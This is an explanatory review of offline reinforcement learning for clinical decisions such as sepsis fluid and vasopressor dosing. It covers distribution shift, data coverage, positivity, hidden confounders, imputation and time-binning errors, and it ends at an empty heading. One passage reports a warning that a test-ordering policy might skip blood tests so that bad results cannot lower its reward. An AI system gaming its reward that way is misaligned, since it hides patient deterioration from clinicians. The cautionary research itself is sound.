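# Distribution shift and sparse state coverage in clinical reinforcement learning

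## What does it mean for a clinical policy to leave its training data?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning for problems that involve a sequence of decisions and a delayed result. A program learns a rule for choosing what to do at each step and scores the rule by how the whole sequence turns out. Much of medicine has this form. A doctor in intensive care adjusts drugs and fluids many times a day, each adjustment changes the patient's condition before the next, and survival, the outcome that matters most, may not be clear until weeks later. Researchers have therefore tried to learn treatment rules from hospital records for ventilation, anaesthesia, cancer, diabetes and other areas of care, with sepsis as the usual test case.

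Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's abnormal response to an infection. Besides treating the infection, doctors give intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. The right amount and timing of each for a given patient remain uncertain, and practice varies widely.

A treatment rule learned from patient records is based on the patients and treatments in them. Little or no evidence supports its advice for patients or treatments outside those records. Saying exactly when a rule's advice falls outside its data requires a few terms.

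### States, treatments and values

The usual framework is the Markov decision process, which *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) builds from five parts. The state, s, is the set of recorded facts, such as blood pressure, laboratory results and age, that represents a patient's condition at one decision point. The treatment, a, is what the patient receives at that point (the technical literature calls it an "action"). The transition probability, P(s′ | s, a), is the chance that a patient in state s who receives treatment a will be in state s′ at the next decision point. The reward, r, is a number that scores what happens, high for good outcomes and low or negative for bad ones. The discount factor, γ, lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the value of a reward for each step it is delayed.

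The Markov assumption is that the present state includes everything about the past that affects the future. Under this assumption, two patients in the same state have the same prospects under the same treatment, even if their histories differ. This is at best an approximation for real patients.

A policy, π, assigns a treatment to each state, or a probability to each possible treatment. The value of a state, V(s), is the total discounted reward to expect from that state onwards if the policy makes all the decisions. Values obey the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

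V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) × [ r(s, a) + γ × Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) ]

The part in square brackets is the value of giving treatment a in state s, usually written Q(s, a). It is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the possible next states, each weighted by its probability. The value of state s is the average of Q(s, a) over the treatments the policy might give.

In an invented example, a treatment brings no immediate reward and leads to a state worth 60 with probability 0.7 or a state worth −20 with probability 0.3. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, its value is 0.99 × (0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 20), or about 35.6. An alternative that also brings no immediate reward but leads to each state with probability 0.5 has a value of 19.8, so the first treatment is the better choice.

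Policy iteration uses this comparison to improve a policy. It starts from any policy, computes the values under that policy, switches every state to the treatment with the highest value, and repeats until nothing changes. If the probabilities and rewards are correct, the procedure quickly reaches an optimal policy. Chen and colleagues give a bound under which the error after each round is at most γ times the error before it.

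The condition is hard to meet in medicine because no one knows the correct probabilities. The "seven times in ten" has to be estimated from patient data. It could come from 700 patients out of 1,000 or from 7 out of 10, and the Bellman equation uses 0.7 in both cases, even though the second estimate is less reliable.

### Why clinical policies learn from old records

Most of reinforcement learning's famous successes, such as those in games, came from trial and error, in which a program acted and adjusted to the results. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) observe in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that even a fully trained policy is a difficult prospect for clinicians, and that using a partly trained one on patients would be "out of the question". Clinical researchers therefore turn to offline reinforcement learning, in which the program learns from a fixed set of past records instead of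 new trials on patients. The way clinicians chose treatments in those records is called the behaviour policy.

A clinical policy trained offline cannot try a treatment it overrates, so the error goes uncorrected until the policy is used on a real patient. A game-playing program that learns by playing will make the overrated move, lose, and lower its estimate.

To do better than the behaviour policy, a new policy has to act differently somewhere, and *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the states it visits will necessarily differ too. Copying the clinicians would avoid this problem but bring no improvement. Unlike a model that predicts which patients will die, which may be used on patients like those it learned from, a treatment policy is supposed to change what happens to patients. Levine and colleagues describe the task as answering "what if" questions, for which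 most machine-learning tools are poorly suited because they assume that new cases resemble the old ones.

### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018) as a way to choose doses of fluid and vasopressor in intensive care. They developed it on MIMIC-III, an open database of 61,532 intensive-care admissions to a Boston teaching hospital between 2001 and 2012. Of these admissions, 17,083 met their criteria for sepsis and had usable data. They tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 hospitals from the eICU Research Institute database, which Philips assembled from intensive-care units across the United States.

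| Part of the problem | In the AI Clinician |
|---|---|
| State | One of 750 groups of similar patient records, formed by a clustering algorithm from 48 variables; two further states mark death and discharge |
| Time step | Four hours, for up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis |
| Treatment | One of 25 combinations: five levels of fluid by five levels of vasopressor, the lowest level of each being none |
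| Transition | Counts of how often patients moved from one state to another after each treatment |
| Reward | +100 for a patient alive at 90 days, −100 for one who had died |
| Discount factor | 0.99 per step |
| Method | Policy iteration |

The team settled on 750 states because more than 1,000 would have left many states with very few patients. Four-hour time steps are coarse for a patient whose blood pressure can collapse in minutes. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) conceded this in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, a reply to critics, and called the interval a trade-off between how often hospitals record data and how well the model can follow sudden changes. They defended the 90-day reward by arguing that treatments which improve short-term numbers, such as blood pressure, have sometimes worsened survival. A discount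 factor of 0.99 fits this focus on survival because an outcome 18 steps away, the full 72 hours, keeps about 83 per cent of its weight.

As a safeguard, the team also left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times, so that the program could choose only among treatments that clinicians had given with some regularity in that state. Even so, the data are sparse. The 750 states and 25 treatments make 18,750 possible pairs. The training portion held 13,666 admissions of about 14 steps each, or close to 200,000 decisions, which would give about ten per pair if clinicians had spread their choices evenly. But their choices were uneven. Twenty of the 25 treatments include a vasopressor, and only 35 per cent of the Boston admissions ever received one.

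On average, the resulting policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than clinicians had given. Patients in the test hospitals had been on vasopressors 17 per cent of the time, and the policy would have had them on the drugs 30 per cent of the time. Critics disputed whether that advice was sound, and the system's developers wrote in 2019 that it was "nowhere near ready" to direct doses at the bedside.

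### Three ways of leaving the data

The simplest way for a policy to leave its training data is to recommend an unfamiliar treatment in a familiar state. For example, a patient with low blood pressure a few hours into sepsis may closely resemble hundreds in the records, almost all of whom received fluid, some with a small dose of vasopressor. If the policy recommends the highest vasopressor dose and no fluid, the records contain almost no evidence of what that treatment does to such patients. The five-transition rule in the AI Clinician guards against the extreme case, a treatment with no precedent.

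A policy can also leave the data gradually, through a series of treatments that each have precedent. Suppose that at each decision it recommends slightly less fluid than usual and slightly more vasopressor, always within the range that some clinicians chose. In the records, clinicians who began this way usually changed course after a few hours, but the policy continues. By the second day the patient has had very little fluid and a long run of vasopressor, a combination that hardly anyone in the records ever reached. Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* that discouraging unfamiliar treatments is therefore not enough, because familiar ones can also lead a patient's course away from the data.

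This second kind of departure tends to compound. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a result about a policy that learns by imitating examples labeled with the correct treatment. If the policy errs at a small rate ε on familiar states and can also learn from the states its own choices produce, its expected number of errors over H decisions grows in proportion to Hε. If it learns only from the fixed examples, the best possible guarantee grows with H²ε, so doubling the number of decisions can quadruple the errors. The errors can multiply this way because one mistake may put the patient in an unfamiliar state, where the low error rate no longer applies, and the policy may go on making mistakes for the rest of the stay. This is a worst case, and Levine and colleagues note that it concerns imitation rather than offline reinforcement learning proper. But the imitating policy learns from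 correct answers, which no set of hospital records provides, so the result gives little reason to expect a clinical policy to do better.

The third departure occurs when the policy is used in a different hospital, population or year, and the patients differ from those in its training data. About one in ten of the Boston sepsis admissions had cancer. If the AI Clinician were used in a cancer hospital, the typical patient might have sepsis after chemotherapy, with hardly any white blood cells, and be taking drugs that few of the Boston patients took. A policy that copied the Boston clinicians perfectly would be just as far from its data there as one that chose very different treatments.

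A change of setting can involve more than a different mix of patients. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) lists calendar time, staffing, clinical protocols and the data collection system as separate things to vary when testing a policy. Some of these alter the transitions, so that a patient in a familiar-looking state responds differently because, for example, the drug takes an hour longer to arrive. Applying the AI Clinician in emergency departments, where much of the early treatment of sepsis happens, is also a change of setting. *Challenges with reinforcement learning model transportability for sepsis treatment in emergency care* (Nauka, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) examined whether data from those departments are adequate for the system. In its entry on the system in emergency care, the review *Beyond Prediction* (2025) reports that fewer than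 1 per cent of patients had complete data by the sixth hour and 49 per cent received no treatment.

In practice, the three overlap. An unfamiliar treatment often leads gradually to unfamiliar states, and a new hospital may bring both. The AI Clinician's output would not reveal the problem. The program assigns each new patient to the nearest of its 750 states, however distant, so even a patient unlike any in the training data gets a state number and a recommended dose.

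### Coverage

Coverage is how well the records represent the states and treatments that a policy would meet and use. Theorists measure it by comparing two shares of time. One is the share that the policy would spend on each pair of state and treatment, which they call its occupancy:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) × Σₜ γᵗ × Pr(the patient is in state s and receives treatment a at step t)

The sum runs over all steps from t = 0, later steps count for less, and the factor 1 − γ makes the shares of all pairs add up to one. The other share, d_data(s, a), is the fraction of the training records that falls on the same pair. The coverage of the policy then depends on the worst ratio between them:

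C = the largest value of d(s, a) / d_data(s, a) over all states and treatments

The ratio C cannot be smaller than 1. A value near 1 means that the records closely resemble the care the policy would deliver. A large value means that the policy relies heavily on at least one pair that the records barely contain, which makes it difficult to learn about the policy from those records (*Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, 2025). If the policy uses a pair that never occurs in the records, C is infinite. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that if C is infinite for the best possible policy, consistent improvement from the data alone is impossible.

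Splitting the ratio in two shows where the departures enter:

d(s, a) / d_data(s, a) = [ d(s) / d_data(s) ] × [ π(a | s) / π_data(a | s) ]

Here d(s) is the share of time patients spend in state s, whatever the treatment, and π_data is the behaviour policy. The right-hand factor grows when the policy favours a treatment that clinicians seldom gave in that state. The left-hand factor grows when patients spend more time in the state than they did in the records, either because the policy's earlier choices led them there or because a new hospital admits more patients in that state. If a policy always gives a treatment that clinicians chose 5 per cent of the time in a given state, the right-hand factor is 20. If the policy also triples the share of time patients spend in that state, the ratio is 60.

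Figures of that size are plausible. In their 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues reported, as evidence of caution, that in 513 of the 750 states patients had received the AI Clinician's recommended treatment more than 5 per cent of the time. The right-hand factor was therefore at least 20 in the other 237 states.

Training data cannot realistically cover every treatment in every state, and it does not need to. Chen and colleagues point out that finding one good policy requires good records only of the states that policy reaches and the treatments it chooses there. For example, a hospital does not need precise knowledge of what happens when a patient in deep shock gets no treatment.

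C is hard to determine. Nobody can calculate it exactly for the best policy, because that policy is unknown. For a particular policy such as the AI Clinician's, researchers can estimate the right-hand factor by counting how often clinicians gave the recommended treatment in each state. The left-hand factor depends on which states patients would reach under a policy that no hospital has used, and before a trial, researchers can estimate that only from the same records whose coverage is in doubt.

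## Which patient states and treatments do clinical records leave out?

A database of tens of thousands of intensive-care patients may hold only a handful of cases of a particular treatment in a particular state. One reason is that the records are spread across many combinations of state and treatment. The other reasons are how doctors practise and how researchers select and trim the records, which can leave some combinations with no cases.

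### Counting the cases

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) uses records of 19,275 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, the Boston database used to develop the AI Clinician. Patients contributed an average of 13 four-hour steps each, for a total of about 250,000 decisions. A grid like the AI Clinician's has 18,750 cells, one for each combination of state and treatment, so an even spread would put about 13 decisions in each cell.

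Thirteen cases are a small sample for estimating the risk of death, and they may come from fewer than 13 patients because someone who stays in the same state on the same doses for 12 hours counts as three cases.

Suppose doctors object that the 750 states ignore five yes/no facts: whether the patient has cancer, heart failure or kidney disease, takes steroids, or is on a ventilator. Adding these facts splits every state into 2⁵ = 32 versions. The number of cells rises to 600,000 and the average falls to 0.4 decisions per cell, so more than half the cells must be empty. The table shows how the same 250,000 decisions are spread over coarser and finer grids.

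| Description of the patient | Treatments | Cells | Average decisions per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 states | 25 | 2,500 | 100 |
| 200 states | 25 | 5,000 | 50 |
| 750 states | 9 | 6,750 | 37 |
| 750 states | 25 | 18,750 | 13 |
| 750 states plus five yes/no facts | 25 | 600,000 | 0.4 |

These averages make the data's coverage look better than it is, because clinicians use some treatments far more than others. In the version of the Boston data used in *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-world Treatment Optimization Applications* (2023), the most common of the 25 treatments accounts for 27.1 per cent of decisions and the least common for 1.9 per cent. The most common treatment combines the lowest dose range of fluid with the lowest dose range of vasopressor. Choices can be even more uneven within a single state. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (2021) reports that clinicians' most frequent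 choice in 722 of 750 states was to give no vasopressor.

In *ICU-Sepsis*, Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas built a simulation of sepsis treatment from the records of about 17,000 of the Boston patients. They kept a treatment in a state only if that combination of state and treatment passed a cut-off of 20 occurrences, which the average combination would not. They removed states where no treatment passed, reducing the number of states from about 750 to 713.

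### Why some combinations are missing

Doctors treat according to severity, so a patient in septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis, quickly gets fluid and vasopressors. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021) point out in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that the records therefore contain no cases of untreated severe sepsis. A larger database would add more patients with severe sepsis but hardly any untreated ones, because doctors at the additional hospitals would treat them too.

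Records also contain little about treating healthier patients. In *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) followed intensive-care patients through periods with and without sepsis and found that clinicians rarely gave vasopressors outside sepsis. A program cannot evaluate the drugs in states where nobody received them. Patients in septic shock made up a small part of the data but accounted for most vasopressor use, so nearly all the evidence about these drugs comes from the sickest patients. People with minor illness are mostly absent from the records because they seldom need hospital treatment. Levine and colleagues warn that a naive program could infer from such data that drugs cause death, because healthy people do not take them.

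Heart-pump data show the same pattern. Tumay, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization*, studied 379 patients in cardiogenic shock, in which the heart cannot pump enough blood to the organs. A small pump supported each patient's heart at one of eight levels, and the task was to learn when to lower the level. Most patients had adequate support and stayed stable. Very few were unstable at a low pump level. A plot in the paper shows that this region is sparse, but the paper does not give its share of the data. These cases are very important for this task because they would show when support has been lowered too far.

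The 17,865 samples in the pump data also cover less variety than the same number of independent samples would. There are about 47 per patient, cut from the recordings with a sliding one-hour window, so neighbouring samples are much alike. Each state consists of 12 measurements at six time points, or 72 numbers, and no two patients are likely to match closely on all of them.

Protocols remove variation in treatment even among patients who are equally ill. Liu, Qiao and Altinel (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Neurocritical and Neurosurgical Care*, give the example of severe hyponatraemia, a dangerously low level of sodium in the blood. Doctors always treat it with concentrated sodium solution, so the records cannot show how patients would fare on ordinary saline or no treatment. For heart pumps, the manufacturer's instructions suggest lowering support two levels at a time and checking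 the patient after each reduction, so larger drops should be uncommon. But Tumay, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices*, note that care teams differ widely in how they reduce support. Such disagreement is often a sign that nobody knows the best treatment, but it also gives a learning program different treatments to compare. A guideline that makes care uniform will leave fewer of these differences in later databases.

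Small groups of patients supply few cases however doctors treat them. If a policy had to learn separately how to treat the tenth of Boston sepsis patients who had cancer, it would have a little over one decision per cell on the full grid. Large fluid doses raise a related difficulty, because there are fewer cases and they are spread over more kinds of patient. In *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Tang, Makar and colleagues (2023) measured how varied the patients were who received each treatment, and found the widest variety at the higher fluid doses.

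Researchers then exclude more patients when they choose which records to use. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues started with 52,501 adult stays in intensive care and kept the 21,189 in which the patient had sepsis at some point. The more recent *Offline Deep Q\* Estimation with Diffusion Models* (2026) requires a minimum score for organ failure within 24 hours of the onset of sepsis and drops stays with severe gaps in the data or invalid treatment records. There are good reasons for such rules, since a program trained on a wrongly recorded dose would learn something false. But patients like those excluded will still need treatment, and some of the dropped records may be poor because the patient deteriorated too fast for staff to keep them accurately.

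The records also stop early. Tang and colleagues used data from 24 hours before the onset of sepsis to 48 hours after it, and the AI Clinician's window was just as long. If a patient is still on a vasopressor on the fourth day, the data don't show how to take her off it. The AI Clinician's data included whether such a patient was alive at 90 days, but not how her doctors treated her after the window. Its estimate for a dose on the second day therefore assumes that care after the window will resemble what those doctors provided.

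### Positivity

Some of these gaps are accidents of sample size and others follow from medical practice. Statisticians have a condition for telling whether a comparison is possible in principle. For a single choice between treating (T = 1) and not treating (T = 0), let X be the recorded facts about a patient. The propensity score is the probability of treatment for a patient with facts x:

e(x) = Pr(T = 1 | X = x)

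Positivity, also called overlap, requires 0 < e(x) < 1 for every relevant patient. With many treatments and states, the requirement becomes π_data(a | s) > 0 for every treatment a under comparison in every relevant state s, where π_data is the behaviour policy. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) raises the philosophical difficulty that, where treatment is certain, it is hard to say what the untreated outcome would mean. For example, if no doctor would ever withhold vasopressors from a patient in deep shock, it is unclear what situation we are imagining when we ask what would have happened without them.

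A treatment probability just above zero satisfies positivity but makes the treatment effect hard to estimate precisely. The uncertainty of the estimate depends on 1/e(x) and 1/(1 − e(x)), where e(x) is the propensity score, and when e(x) is 0.01, 1/e(x) is 100. Statisticians therefore usually assume strict overlap, which means that every propensity score lies between η and 1 − η for some fixed η such as 0.1.

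D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, proved that strict overlap becomes a very demanding assumption as the number of recorded variables grows. Take the difference between the treated and untreated groups in the mean of each variable, ignore its sign, and average over all p variables. If half the patients receive the treatment, strict overlap implies

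average difference ≤ √(λ × B / p), where B = 1 / [η(1 − η)] − 4

λ is the largest eigenvalue of the variables' covariance matrix, calculated separately for the treated and untreated groups, with the smaller of the two values used. It is large when the variables are strongly correlated. For independent variables with a standard deviation of 1, λ is 1, and with η = 0.1, B is about 7.1. Four variables may then differ between the groups by at most 1.3 standard deviations on average. With 48 variables, the number used to define the AI Clinician's states, the limit is 0.38, and with 1,000 it is 0.08. The treated and untreated patients would therefore have to look almost alike on average, but doctors give some patients vasopressors because those patients look quite different from the others.

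Real measurements are correlated, which weakens the result. If a single underlying factor such as general severity drives most of the variables, λ grows with p and the limit need not shrink. Intensive-care data probably lie between the two cases. The theorem also concerns one yes/no treatment at one time, whereas a sepsis policy chooses repeatedly among 25 treatments. But the limit applies to the whole patient population, so collecting data from more patients does not relax it.

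D'Amour and colleagues also derive a limit that is easier to check. Under strict overlap, no program can predict from the recorded facts who gets the treatment with accuracy above 1 − η. If a program predicts correctly 95 per cent of the time, η can be at most 0.05. The usual remedy is trimming, which drops patients whose treatment was nearly certain, but this can remove much of the sample. If prediction is 95 per cent accurate and the researcher wants η = 0.1, trimming can keep at most (1 − 0.95) / 0.1, or half, of the patients, and at 98 per cent accuracy at most a fifth. The result then generally applies only to the patients who remain.

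A looser standard, interpolation overlap, requires only that each treated patient fall within the range spanned by the untreated patients, and vice versa, which avoids extrapolation. *Discrete Optimization for Interpretable Study Populations and Randomization Inference* (2014), which examined deaths from severe sepsis, notes that even this standard is hard to meet with a moderate number of variables.

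### Detail against coverage

Describing patients in less detail leaves fewer empty cells, but it brings back the confounding that the detail is meant to prevent. A confounder is a fact that influences both the treatment and the outcome, and severity is the standard example. Sicker patients get more treatment and die more often, so treatment looks harmful if the state leaves severity out.

In the invented figures below, one coarse state contains 800 patients with milder illness and 200 in shock. Treatment makes no difference to those with milder illness but raises survival among those in shock from 40 to 60 per cent.

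| Patients | Treated | Survived | Untreated | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milder illness | 40 | 38 (95%) | 760 | 722 (95%) |
| In shock | 180 | 108 (60%) | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| Together | 220 | 146 (66%) | 780 | 730 (94%) |

A program given only the bottom row will recommend against treatment for everyone. Splitting the state corrects this error, but the evidence for treating shock then depends on 20 untreated patients, 8 of whom survived. Two or three more splits might leave some groups with no untreated patients.

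Liu, Greenstein and colleagues found this bias in real data. When they grouped patients by their measurements in the usual way, many states included both patients in shock and patients who were not, and the two groups within a state received very different vasopressor doses. Policies learned from such mixed states tend to recommend too little treatment. The team then gave more weight to the measurements most closely related to treatment, clinical condition and survival before forming 200 states. Patients within a state then received more similar doses, which the team took as a sign that the states captured more of what doctors were responding to. It is also a sign of thinner coverage, because when everyone in a state gets a similar dose, there is little data on how other doses would have worked.

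D'Amour and colleagues describe some ways around the dilemma. If doctors base a decision on only a few facts, overlap in those few is enough, however many others the database contains. Researchers can also leave out facts that predict the treatment but have no other bearing on the outcome, such as, perhaps, which doctor was on duty. Both approaches require medical knowledge, because no statistical test of the data can confirm that a state includes every confounder.

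Another option is to simplify the treatments. *Offline Deep Q\* Estimation with Diffusion Models* uses three dose levels per drug instead of five, which gives nine treatments. However, fewer levels mean that different doses are grouped together. Even in the finer grid of 30 treatments that Liu, Greenstein and colleagues used, the top fluid level includes everything above 960 millilitres in four hours, so one litre and three litres count as the same dose.

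Tang and colleagues kept all 25 combinations but assumed that the value of a combination is the sum of a part for fluid and a part for vasopressor. Each state then requires 9 numbers instead of 25, and data on common combinations can help estimate the value of rare ones that share a dose. In a sepsis simulator where clinicians chose at random, this worked better than treating every combination separately when there were fewer than 5,000 simulated patients. With enough patients, treating them separately worked better, because the assumption was not quite true and more data could not correct the resulting error. Hospital databases are small relative to the number of combinations, so the assumption may be worth making for drugs that do not counteract each other.

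An experiment by Gottesman and colleagues shows how much these choices can matter. They sorted patients' current measurements into 100 groups with k-means, a clustering algorithm that begins from randomly placed centres, and learned a sepsis treatment policy from the grouped data. They repeated the process four times on the same data, changing only the random start. The new policies matched the original on 26 per cent of treatment choices (± 5 points). When they doubled the number of groups to 200, the match with the original policy fell to 14 per cent.

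With 100 groups, the average cell holds about 100 decisions, far more than in the AI Clinician's grid, but the advice was still unstable, so thin coverage is probably not the only cause. Moving a group's boundaries also changes which patients it combines. When two treatments have nearly equal values, a small change can reverse their order, but the choice between them then matters little. The experiment does not separate these effects.

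More reassuringly, Choudhary and colleagues built their simulated ward with 30 different random starts and found no significant differences in its properties. The two findings are compatible because averages over thousands of patients can stay stable while the dose recommended for one patient changes.

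## What goes wrong when the record is incomplete or mistimed?

The number of cases in a state is a useful measure of coverage only if patients in the same recorded state are alike in the ways that matter for treatment. Clinical records often omit facts that affect a patient's course, a condition known as partial observability. Patients who need different care can then share one state, which may look well covered even though it contains very few patients of one kind.

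### Hidden differences between patients

Suppose that 1,000 patients have a normal heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen level, but the record omits their blood glucose, which is normal in 900 of them and dangerously low in 100. The doctors know each patient's glucose level. They stop treatment for 800 of the patients with normal glucose, and 760 of those go home. They stop it for only 5 of the patients with low glucose, and 1 goes home. A program that has only the recorded state would estimate that stopping treatment succeeds nearly 95 per cent of the time (761 of 805 patients). A policy that stopped treatment for everyone would succeed for 87.5 per cent of patients overall and 20 per cent of those with low glucose.

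The usual measure of coverage, which divides the policy's probability of choosing an action by the doctors' probability of choosing it, does not detect the problem here. Doctors stopped treatment in 80.5 per cent of all cases, so the ratio for a policy that always stops is 1 / 0.805, or about 1.2. For patients with low glucose, doctors stopped treatment in 5 per cent of cases, so the ratio is 1 / 0.05, or 20.

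The error has a simple form. Let x be the recorded facts, u the unrecorded ones, a the treatment and y the outcome. The records give

P(y | x, a) = Σᵤ P(u | x, a) × P(y | x, u, a)

but a policy that gives treatment a to everyone with recorded facts x will produce

P(y | x, do(a)) = Σᵤ P(u | x) × P(y | x, u, a)

where do(a) means that the policy imposes the treatment, whatever u is. Only the weights differ. In the example, patients with low glucose make up 0.6 per cent of those whose treatment doctors stopped but 10 per cent of everyone in the state. More records of the same kind would only estimate the wrong quantity more precisely. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) calls a confounder like u "unmeasured" and notes that recording every relevant factor can be expensive or even impossible.

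In intensive care, the unrecorded factor u might be mottled skin that a doctor noticed but did not write down. Leaving this out makes treatment look harmful, just as leaving out severity does. An unrecorded family decision to limit treatment has the opposite effect, because patients who were already likely to die receive less treatment. A database will have both kinds of omission, and nobody can work out the direction of the overall error from the data alone.

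Leaving a treatment out of the model can cause the same problem. Riachi and colleagues describe a policy for deciding when to order blood tests, whose reward penalised increases in an organ failure score. The policy could not choose the treatments that influence the score, and the state did not include them. Severely ill patients may have more tests while their scores stay high, so Riachi and colleagues warn that the penalty can wrongly count against frequent testing. In sepsis, leaving antibiotics out of the state could similarly distort the apparent effects of fluid and vasopressors.

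The problem is milder if the past records contain the missing fact and only the policy will lack it at the bedside, as when a test result arrives after the decision. *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding* (2026) addresses this situation. Researchers know u for each past patient, so they can correct the estimate with the second formula, at least for a single decision, but the policy must still treat both kinds of patient alike.

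### A simulated ward with glucose hidden

In *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, Oberst and Sontag (2019) built a small sepsis simulator in which they could hide facts and then check the result. Each simulated patient has a heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen level and glucose level, and can be treated with antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation. A patient goes home when all four measurements are normal and all treatment has stopped, and dies if at least three measurements are abnormal at once. One patient in five has diabetes, which makes glucose fluctuate more.

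Oberst and Sontag collected 1,000 patient records from simulated doctors, who followed a policy calculated with full knowledge of the simulator but took a random alternative 5 per cent of the time. They then hid the glucose and diabetes variables and learned a new policy from the remaining data by counting transitions and applying policy iteration, the method used to build the AI Clinician. They assumed that any treatment never tried in a state would lead to death, and confirmed that the new policy never chose such a treatment.

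The new policy scored higher than the doctors under two standard methods of estimating a policy's performance from past records. But when Oberst and Sontag ran it on 1,000 new simulated patients, it did much worse than the doctors.

To find the fault, they used the learned model to estimate what would have happened to each past patient under the new policy. In about 10 per cent of the records, the patient had died but the model predicted survival. In one of these cases, the policy would have stopped treatment at several points when glucose was dangerously low. The model had no glucose readings, and low glucose was fairly rare, so it had learned that patients usually go home if the other three measurements are normal and treatment stops. The method relies on an assumption about chance events that no data can test. But it is meant to pick out cases for a doctor to review, and a patient's full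 chart may contain the missing glucose readings.

Oberst and Sontag set up the experiment so that the new policy would do badly. It learned from few patients and lacked some facts about them, and the comparison does not separate the effects of these two problems. Real doctors also know less than the simulated ones did, so they may have less of an advantage over a learned policy. Even so, the policy was dangerous although every treatment it chose had been given before in the same recorded state, which is a clear reason to be wary of safeguards based on precedent.

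### Missing and filled-in measurements

Patient records include some facts for certain patients but not others. Doctors often order a lactate test, which can show that tissues are short of oxygen, because something about the patient worries them. A missing result may therefore mean that nobody was worried, or that the patient deteriorated too quickly for anyone to send the sample.

Most learning programs need a number in every field, so researchers fill the gaps. One method carries the last value forward. Suppose a patient's lactate is normal at midnight, nobody repeats the test, and his blood pressure collapses at eight. The completed record shows deep shock with normal lactate, a combination he may never have had. Another method inserts the average of the measured values. That average comes largely from patients whose doctors were worried enough to test them, so a patient who is doing well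 can be assigned a worrying result. Either way, the filled-in record counts as a case in some cell of the grid.

A marker showing which values staff actually measured would let a program treat the others with more caution. But what the marker implies would depend on local habits. In a hospital that measures everyone's lactate every six hours, the fact that a patient's lactate was measured is no longer a sign that staff were concerned.

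A program that decides which tests to order has another incentive to leave gaps in the record. Riachi and colleagues warn that it might avoid regular blood tests because the results could reveal a worsening infection and lower its reward.

Filling in values visibly changed the policy for dosing warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Doctors adjust the dose to keep the INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots, usually between 2 and 3. *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare* (Fatemi, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used data on 28,444 patients from four randomised trials. The average patient had about 27 recorded steps over 605 days, and the gap between visits ranged from one day to three months.

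An ordinary Markov decision process needs time steps of equal length. Fatemi and colleagues first tried one-day steps, interpolating linearly between INR readings to fill the days without a visit. On average, about 22 of every 23 days were filled in this way. Each of those days also counted as a decision to keep the dose unchanged, although no doctor had seen the patient, so the learned policy recommended keeping the dose far more often than doctors had at real visits. The team then tried adding elapsed time to the state instead, but this made the data so sparse that training hardly converged.

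### Binning time

Intensive-care data have the opposite problem, with many events in each time step. Researchers usually divide a stay into equal intervals and average or add up the data in each, which is called binning. Frost, Vaidya and Harris reviewed 50 healthcare studies that used offline reinforcement learning and found that 43 had converted their data to regular intervals (*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, 2026). Sepsis studies conventionally use four-hour intervals, which the AI Clinician made popular.

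Binning discards the order of events within an interval, so researchers have to decide which measurements to pair with which treatment. If they take both from the same interval, the measurements may already reflect the treatment. For example, if a nurse starts a vasopressor at 8.15, most of the blood pressure readings in the 8.00 to 12.00 interval come after the drug. The program then receives a record of a patient with normal blood pressure who is on a vasopressor for no apparent reason. *Off by a beat* (Tang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examines how this error, called look-ahead bias, affects sepsis policies. Frost and colleagues cite that paper for the recommended remedy of pairing each treatment with measurements from the previous interval.

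Grouping the record into time bins can reverse cause and effect. Suppose a patient's glucose is normal at 7.00 and high at 10.50, and a nurse raises the insulin dose at 11.04. With four-hour bins that start at 8.00, the program pairs the higher dose with the normal reading from the previous bin and puts the high reading in the next state. In the binned record, the nurse gives more insulin to a patient with normal glucose, and the glucose then rises.

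Frost and colleagues measured how often this happens in MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston database. Among 12,238 intensive-care patients on continuous insulin, they found 39,342 pairs in which high glucose was followed by an increase in insulin, and 2,049 in which low glucose was followed by a reduction or a stop. Half of the increases came within 14 minutes of the reading, and half of the reductions within 8. A pair is reversed if both events fall in the same bin, which happened to more than 70 per cent of the pairs. Wider bins reversed more.

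These delays make the result almost inevitable. Two events 14 minutes apart have about a 77 per cent chance of falling in the same one-hour bin and a 94 per cent chance with four-hour bins. Binning also hid many episodes of high or low glucose by averaging them with normal readings, and merged separate dose changes into one.

### A simulated trial of insulin policies

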